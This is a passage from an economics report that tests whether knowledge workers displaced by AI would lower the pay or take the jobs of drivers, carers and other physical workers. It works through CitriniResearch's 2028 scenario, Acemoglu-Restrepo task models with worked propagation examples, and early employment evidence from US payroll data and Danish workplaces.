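# Do displaced knowledge workers crowd out non-knowledge workers? Task models, switching costs and the evidence

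## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is taking over work that people do at computers, such as writing software, preparing accounts and answering customers. Some of the people who did that work will need other jobs, and many of the jobs that AI cannot yet do, such as care, construction, cooking, driving and repair, require someone to be physically present. Labour economists have long studied how newcomers arriving in large numbers affect the people already in an occupation. AI raises the question of whether former office workers would lower the pay of carers, cooks and drivers, or take jobs that would otherwise have gone to them.

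The best-known recent version of the claim comes from CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which the investment-research firm published in February as a fictional memo dated June 2028. CitriniResearch calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Within days it had "gripped Wall Street", as Fortune's business editor Lichtenberg (2026) reported, and the trading firm Citadel Securities had responded to it.

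In the scenario, AI agents replace white-collar staff on a large scale, and US unemployment reaches 10.2%. Many of those who lose their jobs take service and gig work, which adds to the supply of labour there and pushes down pay. The memo's example is a senior product manager at the software company Salesforce who earned $180,000 a year. She loses her job in a third round of layoffs, searches for six months and starts driving for Uber, where she makes $45,000, a 75% pay cut. The claim that matters here is about the people who were already driving for Uber. CitriniResearch says their wages fell but doesn't say by how much.

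CitriniResearch tells this as one story. It is really five claims in a row, and if any one of them is false, the harm does not reach the drivers:

1. Knowledge workers lose their jobs, or cannot get the jobs they trained for.
2. They go into non-knowledge work. They do not wait, retire or find other knowledge work.
3. Enough of them do so to matter next to the number of people already there.
4. Wages or hiring in those occupations respond to their arrival.
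5. Demand for the work done there does not grow enough to absorb them.

### From lost tasks to new jobs

A task is one piece of work, such as reconciling an account or changing a dressing. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that one kind of worker usually does. Machines can take over tasks without anyone losing a job. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a model of how automation affects public budgets, uses "displacement" to mean that tasks move from labour to capital while the number of people in work stays the same. An accountant whose software now reconciles the accounts may spend the time advising clients instead. She becomes a displaced worker only if demand for accountants falls so far that she loses her job. The term "displaced worker" also covers a graduate whom no accounting firm hires.

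In this report, knowledge work is work that mainly produces information or decisions and that people can do largely at a computer. Non-knowledge work requires physical presence or manual activity. The labels describe how people do the work, not how much they have to know. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, make nearly the same distinction between "intelligence" and "physical" sectors, and they put surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching in the physical sector. Non-knowledge work therefore includes some well-paid professions that a laid-off product manager could not enter quickly.

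CitriniResearch argues that a displaced knowledge worker couldn't simply find another office job, because AI keeps improving at exactly the tasks she would turn to. A programmer can't switch to managing AI systems if AI can manage them too. The memo does allow for new occupations, such as prompt engineers and AI safety researchers, but in its scenario each new role makes dozens of old ones obsolete and pays a fraction of what they paid. The whole scenario depends on this assumption about how broad AI's abilities become. If AI automated some knowledge occupations and left others short of people, much of the movement would be between knowledge jobs.

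Even if no office would hire them, displaced workers would not necessarily become drivers right away. The scenario's 10.2% unemployment rate means that many people have no job of any kind. A former manager who lives on savings while she looks for another management job does not add to the supply of drivers. Data on these moves are thin so far. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes systematic evidence on how technology reallocates workers as scarce, although anecdotal reports suggest that it does.

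### How arrivals could lower pay or take jobs

Labour supply is the amount of work people are willing to do in an occupation at each wage, and labour demand is the amount employers (or customers) want to buy at each wage. When former managers sign up to drive, labour supply rises. If the number of passengers at the old price stays the same, drivers spend more of the day waiting, and their hourly earnings fall until cheaper rides attract more passengers or some drivers quit. Wage crowding is this fall in earnings for the incumbents, the drivers who were there first.

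A minimum wage, a union agreement or a fixed pay scale, such as a hospital's, may stop pay from falling. The employer then has the same number of vacancies but more applicants, and each newcomer hired takes a post that someone in the usual pool of applicants would have filled. This is called job crowding. It can occur alongside falling pay, and a study that looks only at wages will miss it.

A textbook approximation shows what decides the size of the wage effect:

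change in wage (%) ≈ (growth in demand − growth in supply) ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply)

The two elasticities measure how much hiring and people's willingness to work in the occupation respond to a 1% change in the wage. Suppose former managers entering the occupation raise supply by 10% and demand does not change. If the elasticities add up to 1, the wage falls by about 10%; if they add up to 2, it falls by about 5%. If demand also grows by 10%, the wage does not fall.

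In the memo's scenario, cheap AI-written software lets dozens of new delivery apps compete with DoorDash and Uber Eats, and the new apps pass 90 to 95% of the delivery fee on to the driver. For a while, a driver could face more competitors and still earn more per delivery. Later, autonomous vehicles start to take the work away. Any resulting loss of pay would be due to the automation of driving, not crowding by former office workers, though a driver could not tell which was the cause from his earnings alone.

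How demand moves depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another when their relative price changes. A restaurant meal, for example, needs a cook and a recipe. If AI makes excellent recipes nearly free, the restaurant still needs the cook, and may need more cooks if better food brings in more diners. Inputs with an elasticity below one, like these, are complements, and when one gets cheaper, a larger share of spending goes to the other. Inputs with an elasticity above one are substitutes, and spending shifts towards the one that gets cheaper, as it would if people gave up restaurants for on-screen entertainment.

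Nobody has measured this number directly for knowledge and non-knowledge work as a whole. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, which they borrow from estimates for capital and labour in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligence input. The analogy is loose, even though the number strongly affects whether cooks gain or lose. Workers can also be substitutes for one another, and the closer the substitute, the more directly they compete. A former product manager may be a close substitute for an experienced driver but a poor one for an experienced electrician.

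A person who now earns a quarter of her old salary also spends less, for example on eating out. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) cites the large and lasting earnings losses of workers displaced in the past. Lichtenberg (2026) objects in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* that AI also makes goods and services cheaper, which leaves households with more to spend on other things.

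### The lump-of-labour objection

Many economists will think this claim commits the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any work done by a machine, an immigrant or a woman entering the workforce is lost to somebody else. The American move out of farming is evidence against that belief. About 41% of American workers produced food in 1900 and about 2% did in 2000, yet the move did not itself cause large-scale unemployment. The people who left the farms found other work, much of which had not existed before.

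The crowding claim requires demand in particular occupations to grow more slowly than supply for some period. This can happen while total employment rises, so the claim does not depend on a fixed amount of work. Someone could still commit the fallacy by inferring from "a million former office workers took service jobs" that "a million service workers lost theirs". The history of farming shows that the people who left found other work, but it does not by itself show what happened to the pay of labourers already living in the towns they moved to.

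Kording and Marinescu show that wages can fall without assuming a fixed lump of labour. In their model, everyone who wants work has it, people move freely between sectors, and automation always raises total output. Abundant machine intelligence makes physical workers more productive, but as more people move into physical work, each additional worker contributes less. Whether wages rise or fall depends on the model's parameter values.

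The fallacy is still a useful warning, mostly against treating demand as fixed. It matters more for job crowding than for wage crowding, because a count of jobs lost to newcomers is misleading unless it also includes the jobs that would not exist without them.

### How large is non-knowledge work?

The size of the inflow relative to the existing non-knowledge workforce depends on where one draws the line between the two kinds of work. Suppose non-knowledge work makes up a share s of all jobs and a fraction d of knowledge workers moves into it. The non-knowledge workforce then grows by a proportion d × (1 − s) ÷ s. For a given d, this growth is larger when s is smaller, because more knowledge workers are displaced and there are fewer non-knowledge workers for them to join.

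The table sets d at one in ten and applies the formula to seven ways of separating knowledge workers from other workers in the United States. Kording and Marinescu give four of the measures. The two for 2025 come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey*, which covers what jobs require of workers.

| Where the line falls | Non-knowledge share of jobs | Growth of that workforce if a tenth of knowledge workers move in | Source of the share |
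|---|---|---|---|
| Job requires use of feet or legs (2023) | 29.6% | 24% | Kording and Marinescu |
| Job requires no keyboard (2023) | 34.0% | 19% | Kording and Marinescu |
| Job requires medium strength or more (2025) | 36.0% | 18% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Worker could not telework at the height of the pandemic | about 40% | 15% | Kording and Marinescu |
| Manual occupation (2023) | 44% | 13% | Kording and Marinescu |
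| Job is not white-collar | 50% | 10% | CitriniResearch |
| Job does not offer telework (2025) | 85.3% | 2% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The same number of workers leaving office jobs increases the receiving workforce by a quarter or by almost nothing, depending on where one draws the line between knowledge and non-knowledge work. Some ways of drawing that line are better than others.

The lowest figure, 29.6%, is probably too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physical Demands* guide has no general item for work that needs feet or legs, so the figure probably counts only the use of "foot or leg controls", such as pedals and levers. If so, it excludes a cook who stands at a stove all day but includes an engineer who drives to building sites. According to the bureau's *Occupational Profiles* for 2023, 64.2% of civil engineers had to drive, and practically all had to use a keyboard. In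 the same year, the average American worker spent 56.3% of the working day standing or walking.

The highest figure is unreliable for another reason, which is that telework in the survey seems to depend more on employers' policies than on the nature of the work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Civilian workers* profile, telework was available to 36.2% of civil engineers in 2023 and 85.3% in 2024, though their work did not change that much in a year. Telework does clearly distinguish the most desk-based jobs from the most physical ones. In 2024, business and financial staff sat for 90% of the workday and 61% could telework, while maids and housekeepers stood for 98% of it and almost none could.

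The pandemic figure errs in the opposite direction because it counts work that people could do from home in an emergency, sometimes badly. Teachers, for example, taught online, and Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that their pupils learned less. The keyboard measure is at least stable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 66.1% of workers needed a keyboard in 2021, which leaves almost the same third without one. But this measure counts a nurse who types up notes as a knowledge worker.

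That leaves the 44% of jobs in manual occupations, which is best read as a minimum. Kording and Marinescu class all manual jobs as physical and also include surgeons and teachers, so by their own definition the physical share should be above 44%. They nevertheless calibrate their model with the 29.6% figure. They note that manual occupations receive about 30% of earnings, which is a reasonable measure for weighting workers by pay but a poor one for counting how many people a newcomer will compete with. Together, the job and earnings shares also imply that the average manual job pays a little over half as much as the average non-manual job.

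CitriniResearch asks its readers to multiply the product manager's story by "a few hundred thousand workers across every major metro". The United States has roughly 160 million workers, and 44% of them is about 70 million. If CitriniResearch means a few hundred thousand people in total, they would add less than 1% to those 70 million, which seems too few to make wages fall sharply across the economy. If it means a few hundred thousand in each of, say, twenty large cities, they would add about 8%.

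Newcomers would also spread unevenly, because they would go into occupations that are quick to enter. That is why the memo has them becoming drivers and couriers rather than electricians. If non-knowledge workers are 44% of everyone in work, a tenth of knowledge workers is 5.6% of everyone in work. If all of them moved into occupations that employ one worker in ten, the workforce there would grow by 56%, while electricians might face little extra competition.

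## How task models spread displacement from one group of workers to others

Former managers who start driving for a living may lower drivers' pay, and some of those drivers may then look for work as cooks or carers. AI would then affect cooks even if they never competed with former managers for jobs. Economists trace chains like this with task models, which represent the economy as a list of tasks and determine who does each one. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) built one with many groups of workers to explain why American wages became more unequal between 1980 and 2016. They also used it to estimate how far one group's losses spread to others.

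### From tasks to wages

In the model, firms produce everything by combining tasks. Producing a shirt, for example, includes designing it, spinning and weaving the fibres, dyeing the cloth, and shipping and selling the shirt. Capital (machines and software) can do some tasks, different groups of workers can do others, and many tasks can be done by more than one of these. Firms give each task to whichever can do it at the lowest cost. A worker's cost per unit of a task is the hourly wage divided by the number of units the worker completes in an hour.

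Suppose a building firm needs someone to schedule deliveries to its sites. An office analyst earns $40 an hour and would take one hour. A site foreman earns $30 an hour and would take an hour and a quarter, which costs $37.50, so the foreman gets the task. If AI then takes over much of the analysts' other work and their pay falls to $36 an hour, the firm gives the scheduling to an analyst instead. The foreman loses the task even though AI has automated none of his work. Economists call a task like this marginal, because a small change in wages can move it from one worker to another.

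A group's task share is the portion of all tasks for which it is the cheapest option, with more weight on tasks that account for more of total costs. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that the group's wage depends on this share in a simple way:

w = (y/ℓ)^(1/λ) · A^((λ−1)/λ) · Γ^(1/λ)

Here w is the group's real hourly wage, y is the economy's total output and ℓ is the group's labour supply, which the basic model holds fixed. The group's productivity across all its tasks is A, and its task share is Γ (capital gamma). The elasticity of substitution between tasks is λ (lambda). *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a handbook chapter that extends the model, sets λ at 0.5, a value estimated from Danish manufacturing at which tasks are complements.

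With λ at 0.5, the equation becomes w = (y/ℓ)² × Γ² ÷ A. If a group's task share falls by 1% and nothing else changes, its wage falls by about 2%. This is because the same number of people have to find work in fewer tasks, and firms buy only a little more of those tasks as they get cheaper.

A is on the bottom because higher productivity can lower the wage. If a new tool made analysts twice as fast at everything, but total output and their share of tasks stayed the same, their wage would halve, because the price of analysis would fall faster than the amount bought would rise. In practice, output would grow and analysts would take over some tasks from other people, so their wage would fall less or might not fall at all. Still, AI could lower knowledge workers' pay without automating any of their tasks.

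### What automation changes

When a machine becomes the cheapest way to do a task, the workers who did it lose a share of their tasks. This direct displacement effect lowers their wage by 1/λ times that share, so at λ = 0.5 a group that loses 5% of its tasks takes a 10% wage cut, even if nobody loses a job.

The productivity effect works in the other direction. Firms automate to save money, and the savings make goods cheaper, raise total output and increase demand for all the tasks that people still do. The size of this effect depends on the size of the savings. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that automation cuts the cost of a task by 30%, based on studies of industrial robots. If a group that receives a fifth of national income loses 5% of its tasks, total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) rises by 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Acemoglu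 and colleagues call automation with small savings "so-so" because it takes as many tasks from workers as better technology would but creates less demand for their work elsewhere.

Automation also changes the mix of industries, because cheaper services leave customers with more to spend in industries that employ different people. This effect seems to have been modest in the past. In the baseline results of Acemoglu and Restrepo's (2022) *Supplement to “Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality”*, it explains about 6% of the changes in pay differences between groups of US workers.

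The foreman's case is an example of the ripple effect, in which workers who have lost tasks become cheaper to hire, take marginal tasks from other groups and so lower those groups' wages too.

### The propagation matrix

The propagation matrix is a table of how strongly each group's wage responds to a direct hit on every other group. It includes the later rounds, in which analysts take tasks from foremen, foremen take tasks from labourers, and so on. In symbols, Θ = (I − (1/λ) · ∂lnΓ/∂ln w)^(−1). The term ∂lnΓ/∂ln w records how much each group's task share changes when any group's wage rises by 1%, and I is the identity matrix, which would mean no spreading at all. (Acemoglu and colleagues multiply the whole matrix by 1/λ, so at λ = 0.5 their entries are twice as large.)

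Here is an invented matrix for an economy with two groups:

| | Direct hit to knowledge workers | Direct hit to non-knowledge workers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on knowledge workers' wages | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Effect on non-knowledge workers' wages | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose AI takes enough tasks from knowledge workers that their wages would fall by 10% if they could not compete for other workers' tasks. The first column implies that their wages fall by 6% and non-knowledge workers' wages fall by 2%, before adding the productivity gain that both groups share.

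The ripple has moved part of the loss to other workers without adding to the total. Knowledge workers earn a third of all pay in this matrix, so a 6% loss on their third plus a 2% loss on the other two-thirds equals a 10% loss on their third. The matrix determines these pay shares. Because firms minimise costs, each group's effect on the other must be proportional to its share of total pay, so effects of 0.2 and 0.4 imply shares of one-third and two-thirds.

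Those shares are not realistic for the United States, where Kording and Marinescu's figure of about 30% of earnings for manual occupations would leave about 70% for everyone else. The next table shows how the same 10% hit divides between the two groups under both sets of shares. The left column gives the elasticity of substitution between the groups. Its minimum is 0.5, when the groups share no tasks, and it rises as they can do more of each other's work.

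| Elasticity between the two groups | Knowledge workers earn a third of pay: their wages / others' wages | Knowledge workers earn 70% of pay: their wages / others' wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no shared tasks) | −10% / 0% | −10% / 0% |
| 0.95 | −6.8% / −1.6% | −8.6% / −3.3% |
| 1.25 (the matrix above) | −6.0% / −2.0% | −8.2% / −4.2% |
| 2 | −5.0% / −2.5% | −7.8% / −5.3% |
| Unlimited (identical abilities) | −3.3% / −3.3% | −7.0% / −7.0% |

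Knowledge workers bear more of the loss when the two groups can do fewer of each other's tasks. The groups' shares of total pay matter at least as much. When knowledge workers earn most of the pay, their loss is spread over few other workers, whose wages fall more. In the example, raising knowledge workers' share of pay from a third to 70% roughly doubles the fall in non-knowledge wages, from 2% to 4.2%, even though the groups are no better at each other's work.

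### Can the ripple leave non-knowledge workers worse off?

The table leaves out the productivity gain, which matters a good deal. Acemoglu and colleagues show that automation always raises the average real wage if markets are competitive and firms can obtain more capital at a constant price, as the model assumes.

In the case where knowledge workers earn 70% of pay and the elasticity is 1.25, they lose 5% of their tasks. Each automated task saves 30%, so average pay rises by about 1% (0.7 × 0.05 × 0.3). Displacement directly lowers average pay by 7%, so the gain shared by all workers must be about 8%. Knowledge workers end up almost where they started. Non-knowledge workers still gain about 4%, but crowding halves their raise, which would otherwise have been 8%.

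When there are only two groups, automation that displaces knowledge workers must raise non-knowledge workers' real wages if it raises average pay. Displacing one group cannot lower the other group's wage by more than it lowers the displaced group's wage. So if knowledge workers do worse than average, non-knowledge workers must do better than average. This assumes that machines compete equally with both groups for marginal tasks. The result might not hold if robots were unusually good at physical work.

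Once there are three groups of workers, people whose work AI has not touched can take a real pay cut. Suppose the non-knowledge workers are drivers, who earn 10% of all pay, and electricians, who earn 20%. Former office workers can drive as well as the drivers but cannot do electrical work. The pay loss now spreads evenly over knowledge workers and drivers, at 8.75% each, and does not reach the electricians. All three groups receive the 8% gain, so the drivers end up about 0.7% poorer in real terms and the electricians 8% richer.

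This is the version of the crowding claim that the model can support. How open particular occupations are matters more than the total number of displaced workers, and the harm to drivers is fairly small if average wages rise. In the models with separate physical and intelligence sectors, discussed later, the harm is not guaranteed to be small.

### How Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the ripples

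Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the United States. To measure how many tasks each group lost, they assumed that machines could take over only routine tasks, which follow set procedures. Between 1987 and 2016, the adoption of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery accounted for 45% of the changes in the labour share (the part of an industry's income that goes to workers) across 49 industries. They assigned the losses from automation to the groups that earned most of their pay from routine jobs in those industries.

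A propagation matrix for 500 groups has 250,000 entries, too many to estimate from 500 wage changes. The researchers therefore assumed that more similar groups compete more strongly, and measured similarity by the occupations and industries people worked in around 1980 and by their education and age. They then estimated the strength of competition that best fit how much a group's wage fell when similar groups lost tasks.

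The estimated ripple effects are large. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's baseline estimates, when a group loses 1% of its tasks, its wage falls by about 0.9%. It would fall by 2% if other groups could not share the loss. Acemoglu and colleagues re-estimated the matrix using a somewhat different method and found that a group bears about 45% of the direct effect of its task losses, while other groups bear the rest.

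The 45% describes one narrow group, such as white American-born men in their thirties with a college degree, whose losses other groups can absorb. It does not apply to knowledge workers as a whole. If AI hits nearly all groups of graduates together, the groups most similar to each one are losing tasks too, so fewer groups can absorb the loss, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

The two sets of estimates differ on which groups displacement spreads between. In the 2022 supplement, it spreads mostly between groups that work in similar occupations, and less through shared industries or similar education and age. In the 2025 chapter, similarity of education and age explains all of the spread. Acemoglu and colleagues also allowed for equal competition among everyone in the same kind of job, and for extra competition between groups that do similar jobs, but both estimates were zero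 once they included education and age.

Either result is fairly good news for a driver, because displaced analysts would mostly compete with other office workers or other graduates. Acemoglu and colleagues put the average elasticity of substitution at 2 between college graduates and postgraduates, and at 0.95 between college graduates and people without a high-school degree. Subtracting the 0.5 that comes from substitution between tasks leaves 1.5 and 0.45. By this measure, graduates compete less than a third as strongly with high-school dropouts as they do with postgraduates. Some competition remains, however, and the table shows that an elasticity of 0.95 still passes on a third of the loss when knowledge workers earn 70% of total pay.

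It is hard to judge how reliable these estimates are. The method works only if nothing else lowered the wages of similar groups at the same time. For instance, a minimum wage that lagged behind prices would hurt many young workers with little schooling at once, which could look like competition among them in the estimates. Controls for education and gender reduce this problem but probably don't eliminate it.

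### The results for 1980 to 2016

Acemoglu and Restrepo first compared each group's wage change with the tasks it had lost, without considering ripple effects. Task displacement explained between 50% and 70% of the changes in the wage structure. According to their supplement, real hourly wages rose by 26.5% for the fifth of workers in the least affected groups, about 87% of whom had at least a college degree. In the most affected fifth, which contained almost no college graduates, wages fell by 12% and the share of people in work fell by 16 percentage points.

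Using the full model, which adds the productivity gain, the changing mix of industries and the ripples, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that automation explains about half of the changes in the wage structure and 80% of the rise in the college premium, the extra pay that graduates earn. Automation lowered the real wages of men without a high-school degree by 8.8% and those of women without one by 2.3%. It raised total factor productivity by only 3.4% over the 36 years, so there was little shared gain to offset the losses.

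The ripples mostly reduced the losses of the people automation hit hardest. In the supplement, whose baseline figures differ slightly from those in the paper, men without a high-school degree lost 8.4%, but would have lost 15.1% if they could not have competed for other groups' tasks. Women without a high-school degree had lost far fewer tasks, and the ripples slightly increased their loss, from 2.8% to 3.4%. This is about as close as the estimates come to showing crowding out, but with λ at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the ripples help these women.

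College graduates absorbed much of the losses that the hardest-hit groups passed on. In Acemoglu and colleagues' updated version, automation would have raised the wages of some highly educated groups by more than 40% without ripple effects. With them, college graduates gained 17.6% on average and people with postgraduate degrees gained 22.9%. High-school graduates lost 4.3% instead of 10.1%. A clerk who lost routine work to software could compete for the tasks just above her own, and the people who did those tasks could compete for the ones above theirs, so displacement could affect lawyers' wages even though the clerk presumably did not become a lawyer.

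New tasks have the opposite effect. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that new kinds of work, such as programming and technical design, raised average wages by 7% over the same period. They also reduced competition elsewhere, because workers who obtain new tasks become more expensive and stop undercutting other groups at the margin. CitriniResearch's assumption that AI would also do most new office tasks therefore matters, because those tasks would otherwise draw former analysts back out of other groups' work.

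### What history cannot settle about graduates

All of these estimates come from a period in which automation hit people with less education. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that AI will probably change which tasks machines can do, and that American firms' use of it took off only after 2015, at the end of their data. AI seems to apply to a different part of the workforce. *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), compared several measures of how much of each occupation's work AI could do and found that they converge on high-wage jobs. But these measures cover only what is technically feasible, not whether employers will adopt the technology or whether it will replace workers or help them.

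Nobody has yet observed a large ripple effect from graduates to other workers, but the model gives a reason to expect one. Two groups compete for the same marginal tasks whichever group loses work first, so if displaced clerks could put pressure on graduates, displaced graduates should be able to put pressure on clerks. For the same reason, the 0.95 elasticity is at least relevant to a shock that starts with graduates, even though it comes mainly from shocks to less-educated workers.

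The symmetry holds only for small changes around the existing division of work. Many of the tasks for which graduates and non-graduates used to compete were probably in offices and sales departments, and AI can do much of that work. If it takes those tasks, the two groups may no longer compete for them. Graduates would have to move further from their usual work, into care or construction, where they have less of an advantage and employers would hire them only at much lower wages. That could make the ripple weaker than the historical estimates imply. On the other hand, many lawyers could take driving jobs more easily than a displaced clerk could practise law, and past automation provides little evidence of how many would do so if they had no better option.

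The propagation matrix is also an approximation meant for small shocks. It may be adequate when 5% of a group's tasks disappear, but there is no particular reason to trust it when half of them do, because by then the marginal tasks will be completely different.

The model also compares settled states of the economy before and after automation and leaves out the transition between them. Wages adjust until each group has enough tasks to employ all its members, so there is no unemployment. Yet Acemoglu and colleagues find that groups that lost 10% of their tasks to automation worked 8.2% fewer hours per person, in addition to a 12% fall in relative wages. An extended version of the model lets people choose to work less when pay falls, but this is different from failing to find a job. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues make the same criticism of most current theory, arguing that displaced workers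 go through spells of unemployment, lack the skills for the jobs on offer and face wages that are slow to adjust.

These omissions affect both newcomers to an occupation and the people already in it. If a hospital's pay scale prevents the 2% wage cut in the two-group example, the result must be job crowding instead, which the model cannot show. The model also leaves out any delay while former managers hold out for office work, which the dynamic models with moving costs discussed later try to include.

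The model's worker groups are also a poor fit for this question. They are defined by traits such as education and age, and everyone in a group earns the same wage whatever task they do. CitriniResearch's product manager turned Uber driver could take a pay cut in this model only if every other worker in her group took the same one. The model's results therefore can't show whether a modest fall in graduates' average pay is a small loss for all of them or a ruinous loss for the few who had to leave their profession. How much competition drivers face depends on how many workers leave and which occupations they enter.

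## How many knowledge workers are displaced and where they go

Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both kept records and did sums according to fixed rules, and computers later took over much of that work. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, find that accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their number fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their number grew by 175%.

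Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. Accounting software did the filing and basic arithmetic and left clerks with complex reconciliation and problem-solving. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and those who could earned more. In warehouses, scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left mostly counting and stocking shelves. Many more people could do that work, and their arrival pushed down pay.

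Online shopping also greatly increased demand for warehouse workers, so easier entry probably explains only part of the 175%. But pay still fell, which suggests that the supply of people able to do the job grew even faster than demand. Automation can therefore crowd existing workers by making their own job easier to enter, even if no other occupation has shed workers.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern more widely, across 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured the expertise each task required by how specialised the words describing it were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%, and employment tended to fall because fewer people qualified. Simply losing tasks lowered both wages and employment.

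### Why a job can survive losing tasks

Researchers call an occupation "exposed" to AI when AI could do many of its tasks or greatly speed them up. Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers. These workers won't necessarily lose their jobs, as the economics blogger aleximas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, using a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb.

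In the model, the output of a job is the quality of all its n tasks multiplied together, so doing one of them badly spoils the rest. A worker with productivity a divides h hours equally among the tasks. If her employer automates k of them at quality θ (theta), she divides the same hours among the remaining n − k:

output before = (a·h/n)^n

output after = θ^k · (a·h/(n−k))^(n−k)

A consultant who spends ten hours a week each on research, data analysis, slides and client meetings could spend twenty each on research and meetings if AI took over the other two tasks. If doubling her time on a task doubles its quality, her output rises as long as AI does its two tasks more than half as well as she did. That assumption is optimistic, because few clients want meetings twice as long.

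Whether consultants keep their jobs then depends on how much more consulting clients buy when the fee falls. Suppose each consultant can serve twice as many clients and the fee halves. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, clients buy 41% more consulting, and firms need 29% fewer consultants. If the elasticity is 1.5, clients buy 183% more, and firms need 41% more consultants.

Jobs with only a few tasks are at greater risk from automation. aleximas worries more about truck drivers than consultants, because driving is most of a trucker's job and automating it would save the whole wage. Some occupations that displaced knowledge workers might enter could therefore be shrinking when they arrive.

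The same logic applies to a job's last remaining task. An employer that has automated 19 of 20 tasks has a strong reason to automate the last one, because only then can it do without the worker. Employment in an occupation could hold steady for years and then fall quickly, so steady employment in 2026 is weak evidence about what will happen later.

### Employers are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs

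*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known American evidence. It uses monthly records from ADP, the country's largest payroll provider, to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other occupations, after controlling for events that affected a whole firm. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

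In their August 2026 update of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the three researchers put the gap for young workers at 19% in June 2026, up from 15% a year earlier on the same measure. The 16% figure comes from a different calculation. The gap seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little sign of more dismissals or resignations. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where they use it more to assist their own work.

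No such gap has appeared for experienced workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job displacement across the economy. Total employment in the sample, which covers 3.5 to 5 million people a month, grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*. Employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%.

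Employment of young people fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. The 19% gap comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, which gives 0.81. About half of the gap therefore reflects growth in the less exposed occupations rather than a fall in the exposed ones.

Some of the job growth outside knowledge work may consist of people who would otherwise have become knowledge workers, which matters a great deal for the crowding question. A graduate who would have taken an office job in 2022 but becomes a care assistant in 2026 lowers employment in knowledge work and raises it elsewhere, so she counts twice in the gap between the two.

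As a rough calculation, suppose 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 had jobs in November 2022, two-fifths of them in the more exposed occupations. If employment of young workers in those occupations had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones, they would now have about a million more young workers. But if AI had only redirected people from the more exposed occupations to the less exposed ones, and both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the number redirected would be about 600,000. If all of them had gone into non-knowledge work, they would have added less than 1% to its roughly 70 million workers. If they had all gone into easily entered occupations employing a tenth of American workers, they would have added almost 4% to employment in those occupations.

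Even 600,000 is probably too high an estimate of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring also became more sensitive to technical choices after the researchers improved their data processing.

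The case for AI as a cause is still fairly strong. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations or control for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. But those effects began in 2022, which is very early for a technology that didn't reach most offices until the end of that year or later.

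### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

If AI is why young people aren't getting these jobs, the decline should be larger at firms that use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tested this in Denmark. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering eleven highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and office clerks. It linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations, and compared how these changed for people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and for those that had not.

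In Denmark, using chatbots made almost no difference to workers' earnings or hours. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI fell there, as it did in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use were no more likely than others to cut jobs, hire fewer young people or let more people go.

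Chatbots changed workers' tasks at these firms without displacing the workers. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, and 85% of users spent some or most of the time they saved on other parts of their job.

The Danish result is the best reason to doubt that AI caused the early decline in young people's employment. However, the records stop in December 2024, and AI systems have since become able to do much longer and harder office tasks. The method also cannot detect an effect that is the same at firms with and without chatbots. If firms without chatbots stopped hiring juniors because they expected to need fewer, or because they lost customers to firms that had chatbots, the comparison would show no difference.

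### American graduates in the summer of 2026

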